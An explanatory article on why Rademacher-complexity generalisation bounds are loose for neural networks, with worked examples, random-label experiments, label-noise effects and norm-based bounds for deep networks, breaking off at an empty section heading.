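# Why Rademacher-complexity bounds for neural networks are loose, and how noise changes the looseness

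## What Rademacher complexity measures and how it bounds test error

Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a family of predictive models is on a given set of data. It belongs to statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model fitted to a sample will do outside that sample. The name refers to Hans Rademacher, whom mathematicians associate with the random plus and minus signs in the definition. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) gave the theory of Rademacher complexity much of its present form. The complexity of a family gives an upper bound on the difference between test error and training error that holds for every model in the family at once. For neural networks, the bound is usually far above the difference observed in experiments, and often above 1, where it gives no information about an error rate.

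### Training error, test error and the gap between them

Suppose we have n training examples, each an input x with a label y, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is on a scale from 0 to 1. The natural choice for classification is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a model, or test error, is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The *empirical risk*, or training error, is its average loss on the n training examples. The *generalisation gap* is the risk minus the empirical risk.

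The gap is easy to bound for a model chosen before looking at the data, because its training error is an average of n independent numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average differs from its expectation by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 examples, the gap is within about 0.016 for at least 99% of samples.

This argument does not apply to a trained model. Training selects a model for its low loss on these particular examples, so the model's training error tends to underestimate its risk. The classical remedy is to fix a *hypothesis class* in advance, a set that contains every model training could return, and to bound the largest gap between risk and training error over that set. Such a bound is called a *uniform convergence* bound. It covers whichever model training returns, but, as Rakhlin (2020) points out in *Mathematical Statistics*, it uses nothing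 about the training method except that the returned model lies in the class.

Guarantees of this sort are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The learner chooses a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every model in the class has a gap of at most some ε. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" refers to ε.

For a finite class of N models, one can add up N failure probabilities. The 2024 course chapter *Generalization* derives the result, ε = √((log N + log(2/δ))/(2n)), with natural logarithms. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ε rises only from 0.016 for one model to 0.031 for a million. An infinite class needs another way of counting, and for some infinite classes none works. *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity* (Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the class of all functions from the unit interval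 to itself. For any sample, however large, this class contains a function that equals 1 at the sample points and 0 everywhere else, so its sample average is 1 and its expectation is 0. Swapping the two values gives a loss with training error 0 and test error 1.

### How well a class fits random signs

Rademacher complexity replaces the count of models with a test of what the models can do on the sample at hand. Toss a fair coin for each example and write down a sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. Find the function in the class F whose values on the sample correlate best with those signs, and record the correlation. The *empirical Rademacher complexity* is the average of that record over all 2ⁿ sign patterns:

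R(F) = average over σ of [ max over f in F of (1/n)·(σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)) ]

Here zᵢ is the i-th example, and the maximum is strictly speaking a supremum. Averaging over samples as well gives the expected Rademacher complexity.

For example, threshold classifiers on a line output −1 to the left of some threshold and +1 to the right of it. On three points, these classifiers can produce only four labellings: +++, −++, −−+ and −−−.

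| Random signs | Closest threshold labelling | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +++ | +++ | 1 |
| −++ | −++ | 1 |
| −−+ | −−+ | 1 |
| −−− | −−− | 1 |
| ++− | +++ | 1/3 |
| +−− | −−− | 1/3 |
| +−+ | +++ or −−+ | 1/3 |
| −+− | −++ or −−− | 1/3 |

The last column averages 2/3. On the same three points, a class with a single classifier has complexity 0 because random signs agree with it as often as they disagree. The pair "always plus" and "always minus" has complexity 1/2, and the class of all eight labellings has complexity 1.

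Thresholds fit random signs much less well on larger samples. They can label n points in a row in only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible ways, so by Rakhlin's argument their complexity is at most √(2·log(n + 1)/n), which is 0.043 at n = 10,000. At n = 3 this bound is 0.96, while the true value is 0.67. Nearly all the values of R that theorists publish for neural networks are also upper bounds.

Papers define Rademacher complexity differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Bartlett and Mendelson put an absolute value around the sum and divide by n/2 instead of n, so their complexity is roughly double the one above. Sutherland (2025) omits the absolute value in *Rademacher Complexity* and calls this the more common modern definition.

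### The theorem and its proof

Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let R be the empirical Rademacher complexity of the class of losses, that is, of the functions that send each example to the loss of some model on it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

gap ≤ 2R + 3·√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

The last part, the *confidence term*, depends only on the sample size n and the failure probability δ. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, it is 0.049. The right-hand side requires no knowledge of the distribution.

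The proof uses two ideas. One of them, *symmetrisation*, bounds the average size of the largest gap. Risk is an expectation over unseen data, so the proof replaces it with the average loss on a second sample of n fresh examples, which Sutherland's notes call a ghost sample. This can only raise the expected maximum, because the function that achieves the maximum can now be chosen separately for each ghost sample instead of once for the average over all of them. The proof then pairs the i-th real example with the i-th ghost example. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes no expectation, but it flips the sign of the difference between their losses. We can therefore decide each swap by a coin toss, which gives each difference a random sign. Splitting the maximum over these signed differences into a separate maximum for each sample gives two terms, each with expected value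 equal to the expected Rademacher complexity, which is why the bound has a factor of 2.

*Concentration* turns the statement about averages into one about the learner's sample. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of n independent inputs that changes by at most c when one input changes. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a function exceeds its mean by at most c·√(n·log(1/δ)/2). Replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so the gap exceeds its mean by at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with the same probability. Empirical Rademacher complexity also changes by at most 1/n, so a second use of the inequality replaces the expected complexity with the empirical one. Each use takes half of the failure probability, which turns 1/δ into 2/δ. Because R is multiplied by 2 in the bound, the second use adds a term twice as large as the first, and together they give the factor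 of 3 in the theorem.

The argument is sound. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove the version of the bound that uses expected complexity. If a bound of this kind is far too high, the reason must lie in the quantities that go into it.

### From losses to model outputs

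The R in the theorem is the complexity of the losses, whereas constraints on a model usually concern its outputs. A function has Lipschitz constant M if the distance between its values at any two inputs is at most M times the distance between those inputs. By the *contraction lemma*, if the loss has Lipschitz constant M as a function of the model's output, then the complexity of the losses is at most M times the complexity of the outputs.

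Sutherland's proof works through the sample one example at a time. Averaging over the two values of the first sign turns the first example's term into a difference between two models' losses on that example. By the Lipschitz condition, this difference is at most M times the absolute difference between the two models' outputs, so the proof replaces the former with the latter. It then repeats the step for each remaining example.

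Classifiers that output exactly +1 or −1 do not need the lemma. Their zero-one loss is (1 − y·h(x))/2, where h(x) is the output. Adding a constant to every function does not change the complexity, and a random sign multiplied by a label is still a random sign, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) note in *Deep learning* for the same setting. The complexity of the losses is therefore half that of the classifiers. It is 1/3 for thresholds on three points. For the class of all labellings it is 1/2, so 2R equals 1 and the theorem gives no information about test error. Because the labels drop out of the calculation, label noise can change R only if it changes which hypothesis class the analyst has to use.

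For models that output a real-valued score, the zero-one loss jumps as the score crosses zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The usual substitute is the ramp loss. With two classes and a single score, the *margin* of a prediction is y·h(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The ramp loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of at least γ, and linear in between, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. It is never below the zero-one loss, so a bound on its expectation also bounds test error. However, correct predictions with a margin below γ now count as partial errors in the training loss. A larger γ therefore lowers the complexity term but raises the training loss.

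### Linear models as a worked case

Linear models show all of this in numbers. Let the class contain every function x ↦ w·x whose weight vector w has length at most B, and let every input have length at most C. For a given sign pattern the best w points along the vector σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ, so the largest correlation is B/n times the length of that vector. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the square produces products σᵢσⱼ, which average to zero whenever i and j differ, and only the squared lengths of the inputs remain. They add up to at most nC². So

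R ≤ B·C/√n

This is the simplest *norm-based bound* because it does not include the number of weights. It is also close to exact as a statement about outputs. The lecture slides *RC of Simple Nets* call it tight and cite Khinchine's inequality, which limits the overestimate to a factor of √2 when all inputs have length C.

Suppose n = 10,000, inputs have length 1, δ = 0.01 and the loss is a ramp loss with γ = 1. With a weight norm of 10, R is at most 0.1 and the bound is 0.2 + 0.049, or about 0.25, which is a usable guarantee. With a weight norm of 1,000, R is at most 10 and the bound is about 20, although the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1. According to the same slides, long training can make the weight norm large.

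The bound reaches 20 because R was estimated with the contraction lemma, which uses the slope of the ramp but not the fact that it levels off. The exact value of 2R cannot exceed 1. For losses between 0 and 1, the signed sum is largest when the loss is 1 at every plus sign and 0 at every minus sign, and on average half the signs are plus, so R is at most 1/2. But even the exact value may not make the bound informative. Suppose the 10,000 inputs are mutually perpendicular. Then the weight vector σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ has length 100 and fits the sign pattern σ with margin 1 on every example, so 2R is exactly 1. Using this value would lower the bound from 20 to about 1.05, which is still uninformative because a weight norm of 100 is enough to fit any labelling.

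### Where the slack can enter

Symmetrisation looks like a natural suspect, since it brings in an imaginary sample and then splits a maximum in two. A lower bound clears it of most of the blame. Bartlett and colleagues state the result in both directions for functions with values between 0 and 1, using the definition of R with the absolute value and averaging over samples:

R/2 − √(log 2/(2n)) ≤ expected largest gap ≤ 2R

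The gap here is the absolute difference between training and test error, so it also counts cases where training error is higher. At n = 10,000 the subtracted term is 0.006, so if R is 0.1, the expected largest gap over the class lies between 0.044 and 0.2. Rakhlin proves a similar pair of inequalities, again with an extra term of order 1/√n. Symmetrisation can therefore loosen the bound by a factor of about four plus a small term, which is far too little to explain a bound of 20 when the observed gap is a few hundredths.

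For some problems, the bound is fairly tight once the sample is large enough. Daskalakis and colleagues took the class of all intervals, estimated the probability that a standard normal variable falls in each one, and plotted the bound alongside the largest error over all intervals. The bound was very loose for small samples, but by about a thousand samples they judged it quite close to the actual error.

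That leaves the choice of class, the upper estimate of its complexity, and the constants.

The choice of class matters because the theorem bounds the worst model in the class, while the learner cares only about the one that training returned. Bartlett and colleagues call this step "crude", but they note that for classification, no learning method can improve on the resulting rate by more than a constant factor on every distribution. A better bound therefore requires an assumption about the data or the method. For example, if a suitably simple class contains a model that predicts perfectly, the risk of the model with the lowest training error can shrink roughly like 1/n, while the largest gap over the class generally shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Random label errors rule out a perfect predictor, but Bartlett and colleagues list other conditions under which fast rates are still possible.

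An analyst can place the same predictor in different classes, and the complexity bound depends on which class they choose. Rebeschini (2022), in *Rademacher Complexity. Examples*, also considers linear models whose weights have absolute values summing to at most B. The complexity of this class is at most B·√(2·log(2d)/n) times the largest absolute entry of any input, where d is the number of input coordinates. Take d = 1,000, inputs whose entries are all ±1/√1000, and a weight vector with a single non-zero entry of 10. Its length and its sum of absolute values are both 10. At n = 10,000, the class defined by length gives R ≤ 0.1, while the class defined by the sum gives R ≤ 0.012 for the same predictor and data. For deep networks, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, describe the whole parameter space as hopelessly large, and survey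 work that recovers informative bounds by restricting the class to models the training algorithm visits.

The theorem requires a class that does not depend on the sample, yet analysts routinely insert the weight norm they measured after training. This is valid if they apply the theorem to a sequence of classes with norm limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and divide δ among them. For a norm near 1,000, one way of dividing δ raises the confidence term only slightly, from 0.049 to about 0.067.

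Bounds use an upper estimate of the complexity because the exact value is hard to compute. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that one sample and one draw of the random signs are enough, in principle, for a good approximation. But this requires finding the function in the class that best fits those signs, an optimisation they describe as hard for interesting classes. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that the computation is NP-hard for some classes, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Several experimenters have trained networks on random labels, but this gives only a lower estimate, since the class may contain a function that fits the labels better than the trained network does. An upper bound has to come from a formula, and for deep networks the formula typically multiplies together a norm for every layer, so each layer can make the bound looser.

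The constants in the bound matter least. Leroux and colleagues give a version of the theorem with log(1/δ) in place of log(2/δ), which lowers the confidence term in the running example from 0.049 to 0.046. Removing the factor 2 in front of R would reduce a complexity term of 20 to 10, which is still too large to be useful.

### Measuring looseness

A bound is *vacuous* if it is no smaller than the largest value the loss can take, which is 1 for classification error. *Looseness* in the plain sense is the difference between the bound and the actual generalisation gap. One can also take their ratio, or ask how many training examples would bring the bound below 1 if everything else in the formula stayed the same. Suppose both linear models above have an actual gap of 0.02:

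| | Weight norm 10 | Weight norm 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound at n = 10,000 | 0.25 | 20.05 |
| Difference | 0.23 | 20.03 |
| Ratio | 12 | about 1,000 |
| Sample size at which the bound falls below 1 | 620 | about 4 million |

The required sample size does not depend on the actual gap. Its calculation also assumes that the weight norm stays constant as the amount of data grows, which may not be true in real training.

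### Four places for noise

The random signs in the definition of R are used only in the analysis, not to train the final model. They are separate from noise in the data or in the network, which can enter at four points.

- **Labels:** some training examples carry a wrong y, through mistakes in collection or because an experimenter flipped them on purpose.
- **Inputs:** random disturbances alter x before it reaches the network.
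- **Activations:** the network adds random numbers to the outputs of its internal units as it computes a prediction.
- **Weights:** random numbers shift the parameters themselves, so that each draw of the noise gives a slightly different model.

Any of these can change the actual gap as well as the bound, and the measures of looseness may then disagree. For example, if fitting noisy labels doubles the linear model's weight norm from 10 to 20 and raises its actual gap from 0.02 to 0.10, the bound rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The difference between the bound and the actual gap then grows from 0.23 to 0.35, while the ratio of the bound to the gap falls from about 12 to 4.5.

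## Image networks that fit random labels

Rademacher complexity is highest when a class of models can fit every possible labelling of the sample. Training ordinary image classifiers on random labels is one way to test how close they come to this. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran this test on several standard networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Without regularisation, every network learned at least 95% of the random labels.

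### The experiment

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. A neural network turns an image's pixels into a score for each class by passing them through layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional designs, which apply the same small filters all over the image. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. These networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or at least 24 per training image. They were trained with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples.

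They then repeated the training, with the same settings, on altered copies of the data. In one copy, each training image had a random label that stayed fixed throughout training. In another, the same random permutation rearranged the pixels of every training and test image, which scrambles the pictures but loses no information. A third copy used a different permutation for each image, and a fourth replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks could still fit the training set in each case. Inception began to fit the noise images sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do.

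| Network (CIFAR-10, errors in %) | Test error, true labels, no regularisation | Test error, true labels, regularised | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | 14.3 | 11.0 | 0 | 90.2 |
| AlexNet | 23.9 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 47.6 | 46.7 | 0 | 89.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 49.5 | 49.6 | 0.7 | 89.4 |

Training error on the true labels was at most 0.2% in all these runs, so the test error almost equals the generalisation gap. Random guessing gives a test error of 90%.

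The "regularised" column refers to explicit regularisation, meaning techniques added to discourage overfitting. These were weight decay, which penalises large weights, and, for the two convolutional networks, random cropping of the training images. Regularisation had a larger effect on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Random image alterations, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training) together cut the gap of a full-size Inception network from 40 percentage points to 14. But weight decay and dropout only slightly reduced the same architecture's ability to memorise random labels, from 95% of them to 91%.

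### From random labels to maximal complexity

Zhang and colleagues point out that their test closely resembles the definition of Rademacher complexity, and they conclude that the complexity of these networks, as classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, must be about 1. Their argument is missing two steps, because the definition uses two signs while CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and it averages over all sign patterns while an experimenter can try only a few.

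The first step is easier with losses than with outputs. The losses fit a sign pattern best if the network misclassifies exactly the images whose sign is plus, and training can produce such a network if those images have wrong labels. Suppose each image's label has probability p of being replaced by a class drawn uniformly from all ten. The replacement is the true class one time in ten, so the label is wrong with probability 0.9p. At p = 5/9 this is one half, and the wrong labels are distributed like the plus signs in a series of fair coin tosses. A network that fits all the labels therefore achieves the best possible correlation with those signs. Zhang and colleagues varied p from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10, and their networks reached zero training error throughout.

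A single series of tosses is nearly enough for the second step. Flipping one sign changes the best correlation by at most 1/n, once we subtract 1/2 from every loss, which leaves the complexity unchanged. By McDiarmid's inequality, one perfect fit at n = 50,000 then shows with 99% confidence that R is at least 0.493, just below its ceiling of 0.5. With δ = 0.01, the theorem gives

gap ≤ 2 × 0.5 + 0.022 = 1.022

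and using 0.493 instead would still leave the bound just above 1. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, also restate their argument in terms of losses, and expect the complexity to be close to its maximum.

For some networks we can prove that every labelling is possible. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that fits any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. It first projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide. Each of its n hidden units outputs zero up to a threshold and rises linearly after it, and the thresholds alternate with the projected inputs, starting below the first. The first input activates only the first unit, so that unit's output weight can be set to give the right label. The second input activates the first two units, so the second weight can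 then be set to give the second label, and so on for all n inputs. For CIFAR-10 this network would need 50,000 hidden units, far more than the 512 per layer in the MLPs above, so the evidence that the trained networks can fit any labels is still experimental.

The bound of 1.022 applies to every network with the same architecture, whatever labels it was trained on. The unregularised Inception network trained on true labels has a gap of 0.14, so the looseness is 0.88 and the bound is about seven times the gap. The one trained on random labels has a gap of 0.90, so the looseness is only 0.12. By the lower bound in the previous section, the largest absolute gap over the whole class is at least about 0.25 on average, even when the labels are true, so no sharper proof could bring a two-sided bound for the whole class down to 0.14.

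### Partly corrupted labels

Zhang and colleagues find that test error rises steadily to 90% as the proportion of corrupted labels increases. *mixup* (2017) reports a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with another convolutional network, an 18-layer ResNet. After ordinary training, this network had a training error below 1% on both the intact and the corrupted labels.

That experiment used clean test labels, but the gap is defined for new data with the same noise as the training data. A uniformly random label disagrees with any prediction nine times in ten, so replacing a proportion p of the test labels with random ones would change a test error of e to (1 − p)·e + 0.9p. The table applies this correction and assumes zero training error when no labels are corrupted.

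| Corrupted labels | Test error, clean labels | Test error, equally corrupted labels | Actual gap | Bound | Looseness | Ratio of bound to gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0.06 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 18 |
| 20% | 16.6% | 31.3% | 0.31 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 44.6% | 67.3% | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 73.9% | 86.8% | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

The bound stays the same as the noise increases, because the function class is the same. It looks much tighter by either measure only because the network's predictions get worse. Part of the rise in the gap is unavoidable for a model that fits every training label. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) observe in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that such a model has no training error, so its gap is at least the error of the best possible predictor. With half the labels corrupted, even someone who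 knew the true class of every image would be wrong on 45% of the noisy test labels.

In the same data, the looseness rises again when the network memorises fewer wrong labels. Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, makes individual wrong labels harder to memorise. With half the labels corrupted, it reduced the error on clean test labels from 44.6% to 12.7%, and the network's predictions disagreed with 86% of the corrupted training labels. The actual gap works out at about 0.06 with mixup, instead of 0.67. The architecture is the same, so the bound is still 1.02, and the looseness goes back up to 0.97.

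A larger class of networks can even perform better on noisy data. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best validation performance required a higher-capacity network when some of the examples were noise. The paper's hypothesis is that spare capacity lets a network fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it learns from the others. Enlarging a class never lowers its Rademacher complexity, so the bound can get worse while performance improves.

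### How much the experiment rules out

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment counts against the idea that training reaches only a small and simple part of the functions an architecture can express. If that part were simple, the largest gap between training and test error among its functions would be small, so the high test error on random labels would come with high training error. Training error was not high, although the optimiser and its settings were unchanged. The reachable functions are also varied. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks from different starting weights on the same random labels and found that they made different predictions on test images, unlike networks that generalise.

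Training on true labels does not remove the capacity to memorise either. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*) gave each ImageNet picture a random label in addition to its true one. They trained an image network on the true labels, and a single extra layer was trained to predict the random labels from the network's internal features. By the end, this layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, although those labels had no influence on the features. The same layer failed when attached to an untrained network. Penalising the ability to predict random labels raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it for a different network on CIFAR-100, so this ability is an unreliable guide to the actual gap.

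Zhang and colleagues say that their conclusion holds "unless we further restrict the network", so a smaller class might still give a useful bound. A limit on the size of the weights might work. In their experiments, AlexNet with weight decay fitted the true labels perfectly but failed to converge on random ones, though this may only mean that the optimiser got stuck. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) provides better evidence. It compares networks trained on true and random CIFAR-10 labels using several measures based on the size of the weights. All of the measures were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the size of the training set. A limit on the weights could therefore include the networks that training finds for true labels and exclude those it finds for random ones, but it would still have to be tight enough to give a bound below 1.

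The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues propose that a measure cannot be a good measure of generalisation if it is the same on natural and randomised data. The complexity of the full class fails this test because it is the same on both. A complexity bound that accounts for how far training has moved the weights might pass, because that distance can depend on the labels.

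Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that some older bounds pass already. One of them assigns each model h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

gap ≤ √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n))

If P gives higher probability to models that compress into small files, a compressible model gets a small bound even when the class can fit any labels. A network that has memorised random labels cannot be very compressible, because it has to store one of 10ⁿ equally likely labellings. On average, log(1/P(h)) is therefore at least n·log 10, so the bound is at least about √(log(10)/2) = 1.07, however large the sample. For a network with millions of weights trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, Wilson cites a calculation by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the test error to 16.6% with at least 95% probability.

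### Simpler models do the same

Kernel machines, like deep networks, can fit random labels and still predict well when trained on true ones. A kernel machine classifies a new image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. With a suitable measure of similarity, such as the Gaussian kernel, solving n linear equations gives weights that fit any labelling of n distinct images. Zhang and colleagues did this with the true labels of MNIST and got a test error of 1.2%. On CIFAR-10 the error was 46%, or 17% when they first passed the images through a layer of random filters.

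Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, compared two kernels on MNIST. The Laplacian kernel needed 4 passes through the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, while the Gaussian kernel needed 20 for the true labels and 873 for random ones. Their test errors on the true labels were similar, about 1.6% and 1.2%. How easily a training method fits noise is therefore a poor guide to how well the model predicts, at least for these kernels.

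Wilson makes the same point with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian relative of the kernel machine. It reproduces the CIFAR-10 results for partly corrupted labels, fitting all the training labels while its test performance declines steadily as the noise increases. Wilson concludes that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because compression-type bounds had been available for decades. Zhang and colleagues still thought in 2021 that a full mathematical account was missing. Both accept that Rademacher complexity gives no useful guarantee for a class that can fit noise, and the kernel results show that this failure does not depend on depth.

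## Deep networks bounded by the norms of their weights

The class of all networks with a given architecture can fit any labels, so a useful guarantee needs a smaller class. Limiting the size of the weights can provide one. This works for linear models, whose complexity is at most B·C/√n when the weight vector has length at most B and the inputs have length at most C. For deep networks, theorists repeat the argument layer by layer, which gives a bound containing a product of norms, one for each layer.

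Consider a network with L layers and a single output score. It multiplies the input by a matrix W₁, applies the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) to each entry of the result, multiplies by W₂, and so on up to W_L, which has one row and produces the score. The size of a matrix can be measured by its *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or by its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm and can be much smaller. For example, a rotation in 100 dimensions leaves all lengths unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 10.

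### Peeling off a layer

Suppose the Frobenius norms of the layers are at most B₁, …, B_L. We want to bound the largest correlation that the network's scores can have with the random signs σᵢ. The last layer is easy to remove because the score is W_L a(x), where a(x) is the vector of outputs from the last hidden layer. The signed sum of the scores is therefore W_L(σ₁a(x₁) + … + σₙa(xₙ)), which is at most B_L times the length of the vector in parentheses.

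Removing a hidden layer takes more work because of the ReLU. Write the layer's output as relu(W·g(x)), where g(x) is what enters the layer and W has Frobenius norm at most B. Each row of W feeds one unit. Multiplying a row by a positive number multiplies the unit's output by the same number, so the squared length of the signed sum is

‖w₁‖²·s₁² + ‖w₂‖²·s₂² + …

where wⱼ is the j-th row and sⱼ is the signed sum for unit j after scaling its row to length 1. The squared row lengths add up to at most B². To make the total as large as possible, one should therefore give the whole allowance to the unit with the largest |sⱼ|, and the layer reduces to a single unit with a weight vector of length B.

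The absolute value of s is either s or −s, and flipping all the random signs does not change an average over them. The average maximum of |s| is therefore at most twice the average maximum of s. The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU at no further cost, since its Lipschitz constant is 1. Altogether,

average max ‖Σ σᵢ·relu(W·g(xᵢ))‖ ≤ 2·B·average max ‖Σ σᵢ·g(xᵢ)‖

Theorists call this step *peeling*. It has removed one layer at the price of that layer's norm and a factor of 2. After L − 1 such steps only the inputs are left, and the average length of their signed sum is at most C·√n, as in the linear case. The result is

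R ≤ 2^(L−1)·B₁·…·B_L·C/√n

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved a bound of this form for a broader family of norms. The number of units per layer does not appear in it, so it applies even to infinitely wide networks. But its factor of 2^(L−1) doubles with every layer, even if all the norms are 1.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way to stop these factors from multiplying. Let S be the signed sum of the scores. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

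average max S ≤ (1/λ)·log(average max exp(λS))

Peeling also works inside the exponential. Each step still doubles the quantity inside the logarithm, but the logarithm turns 2^L into L·log 2, which is added to the bound after division by λ. A larger λ makes this term smaller and makes another term, which comes from the random variation of the signed sum of the inputs, larger. The best compromise gives

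R ≤ B₁·…·B_L·C·(√(2·log 2·L) + 1)/√n

For 50 layers, the depth factor is now about 9 instead of 2⁴⁹, which is over 500 trillion.

### A five-layer example

For a network with five layers of Frobenius norm 10, inputs of length 1 and n = 60,000 (the size of the MNIST training set), the product of the norms is 100,000, and dividing by √60,000 gives 408. Repeated peeling multiplies this by 16, giving a complexity of about 6,500. The formula of Golowich and colleagues multiplies it by 3.63 instead, giving 1,483. Their improved treatment of depth reduces the complexity by a factor of about four, but it still needs to fall below 1/2.

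These figures describe the complexity of the scores. To bound the test error, we divide them by the margin γ of the ramp loss (from the contraction lemma) and multiply by 2 (from the theorem).

| Margin γ | 2R/γ at n = 60,000 | Sample size at which 2R/γ falls to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,966 | 530 billion |
| 10 | 297 | 5.3 billion |
| 100 | 30 | 53 million |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 530,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 5,300 |

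The sample size in the last column is calculated without the confidence term and with the norms and margins held fixed as the data grow. A later section discusses why they may not stay fixed.

The formula must include the margin because the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies the product of norms and every margin by 10, but changes no prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with the margin but without the norms would be invalid, because scaling up the weights could make it arbitrarily small. The bound therefore depends on the ratio of the product of norms to the margin. In the example, no score can exceed 100,000, so a margin of 10,000 is possible in principle, but only if the network stretches its inputs a tenth as much as its norms allow.

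With γ = 1 and the same 60,000 examples, the bound falls below 1 once the Frobenius norm of each of the five layers shrinks to about 2. A typical weight in a layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs then has a magnitude of about 0.004.

### Replacing Frobenius norms with spectral norms

A layer of large Frobenius norm may still stretch every input only a little, as a rotation does. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that takes this into account. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i, and let bᵢ be the sum of the lengths of its rows, after subtracting a reference matrix chosen before training. The reference can be zero, or it can be the layer's starting weights, an idea to which a later section returns. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ satisfy

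test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ(C·S·T/(γ·√n) + √(log(1/δ)/n))

where S = s₁·…·s_L and T = ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2). The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, including one that depends on the width of the network.

The proof uses *covering numbers*. A covering number is the smallest number of models needed so that every model in the class is close to one of them on the sample. Bartlett and colleagues first cover the possible outputs of a single layer with a finite list of matrices, then extend the cover through the network layer by layer. Each later layer multiplies an approximation error by at most that layer's spectral norm, which gives the product S. The factor T comes from the number of matrices needed for each layer. A standard integral then converts the size of the cover for the whole network into a bound on Rademacher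 complexity.

Whether this helps depends on the weight matrices. Suppose the first four layers in the example are rotations in 100 dimensions and the last is a single row with norm 10. All five still have Frobenius norm 10, but the product of their spectral norms is 10. S·T/√n is then about 33, compared with 1,483 from the Frobenius formula. If every layer instead has a single non-zero row, each spectral norm is also 10, and S·T/√n is about 4,600, which is worse than the Frobenius formula. Both figures leave out the hidden constants and logarithms, so even the smaller one is far from a guarantee.

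Label noise changes this bound, although it leaves the complexity of the full class unchanged. Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, without regularisation. Before normalisation, the margins looked similar in the two cases. After division by S·T and a factor for the size of the inputs, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, so the bound was higher for the network with the larger generalisation gap. The product of the spectral norms kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but the normalised margins stabilised. By this measure, CIFAR-100 with true labels was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The paper plots margins and gives no numerical value for the bound, so the experiment supports using the bound to rank tasks but does not show how loose it is.

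### How much of the product is real

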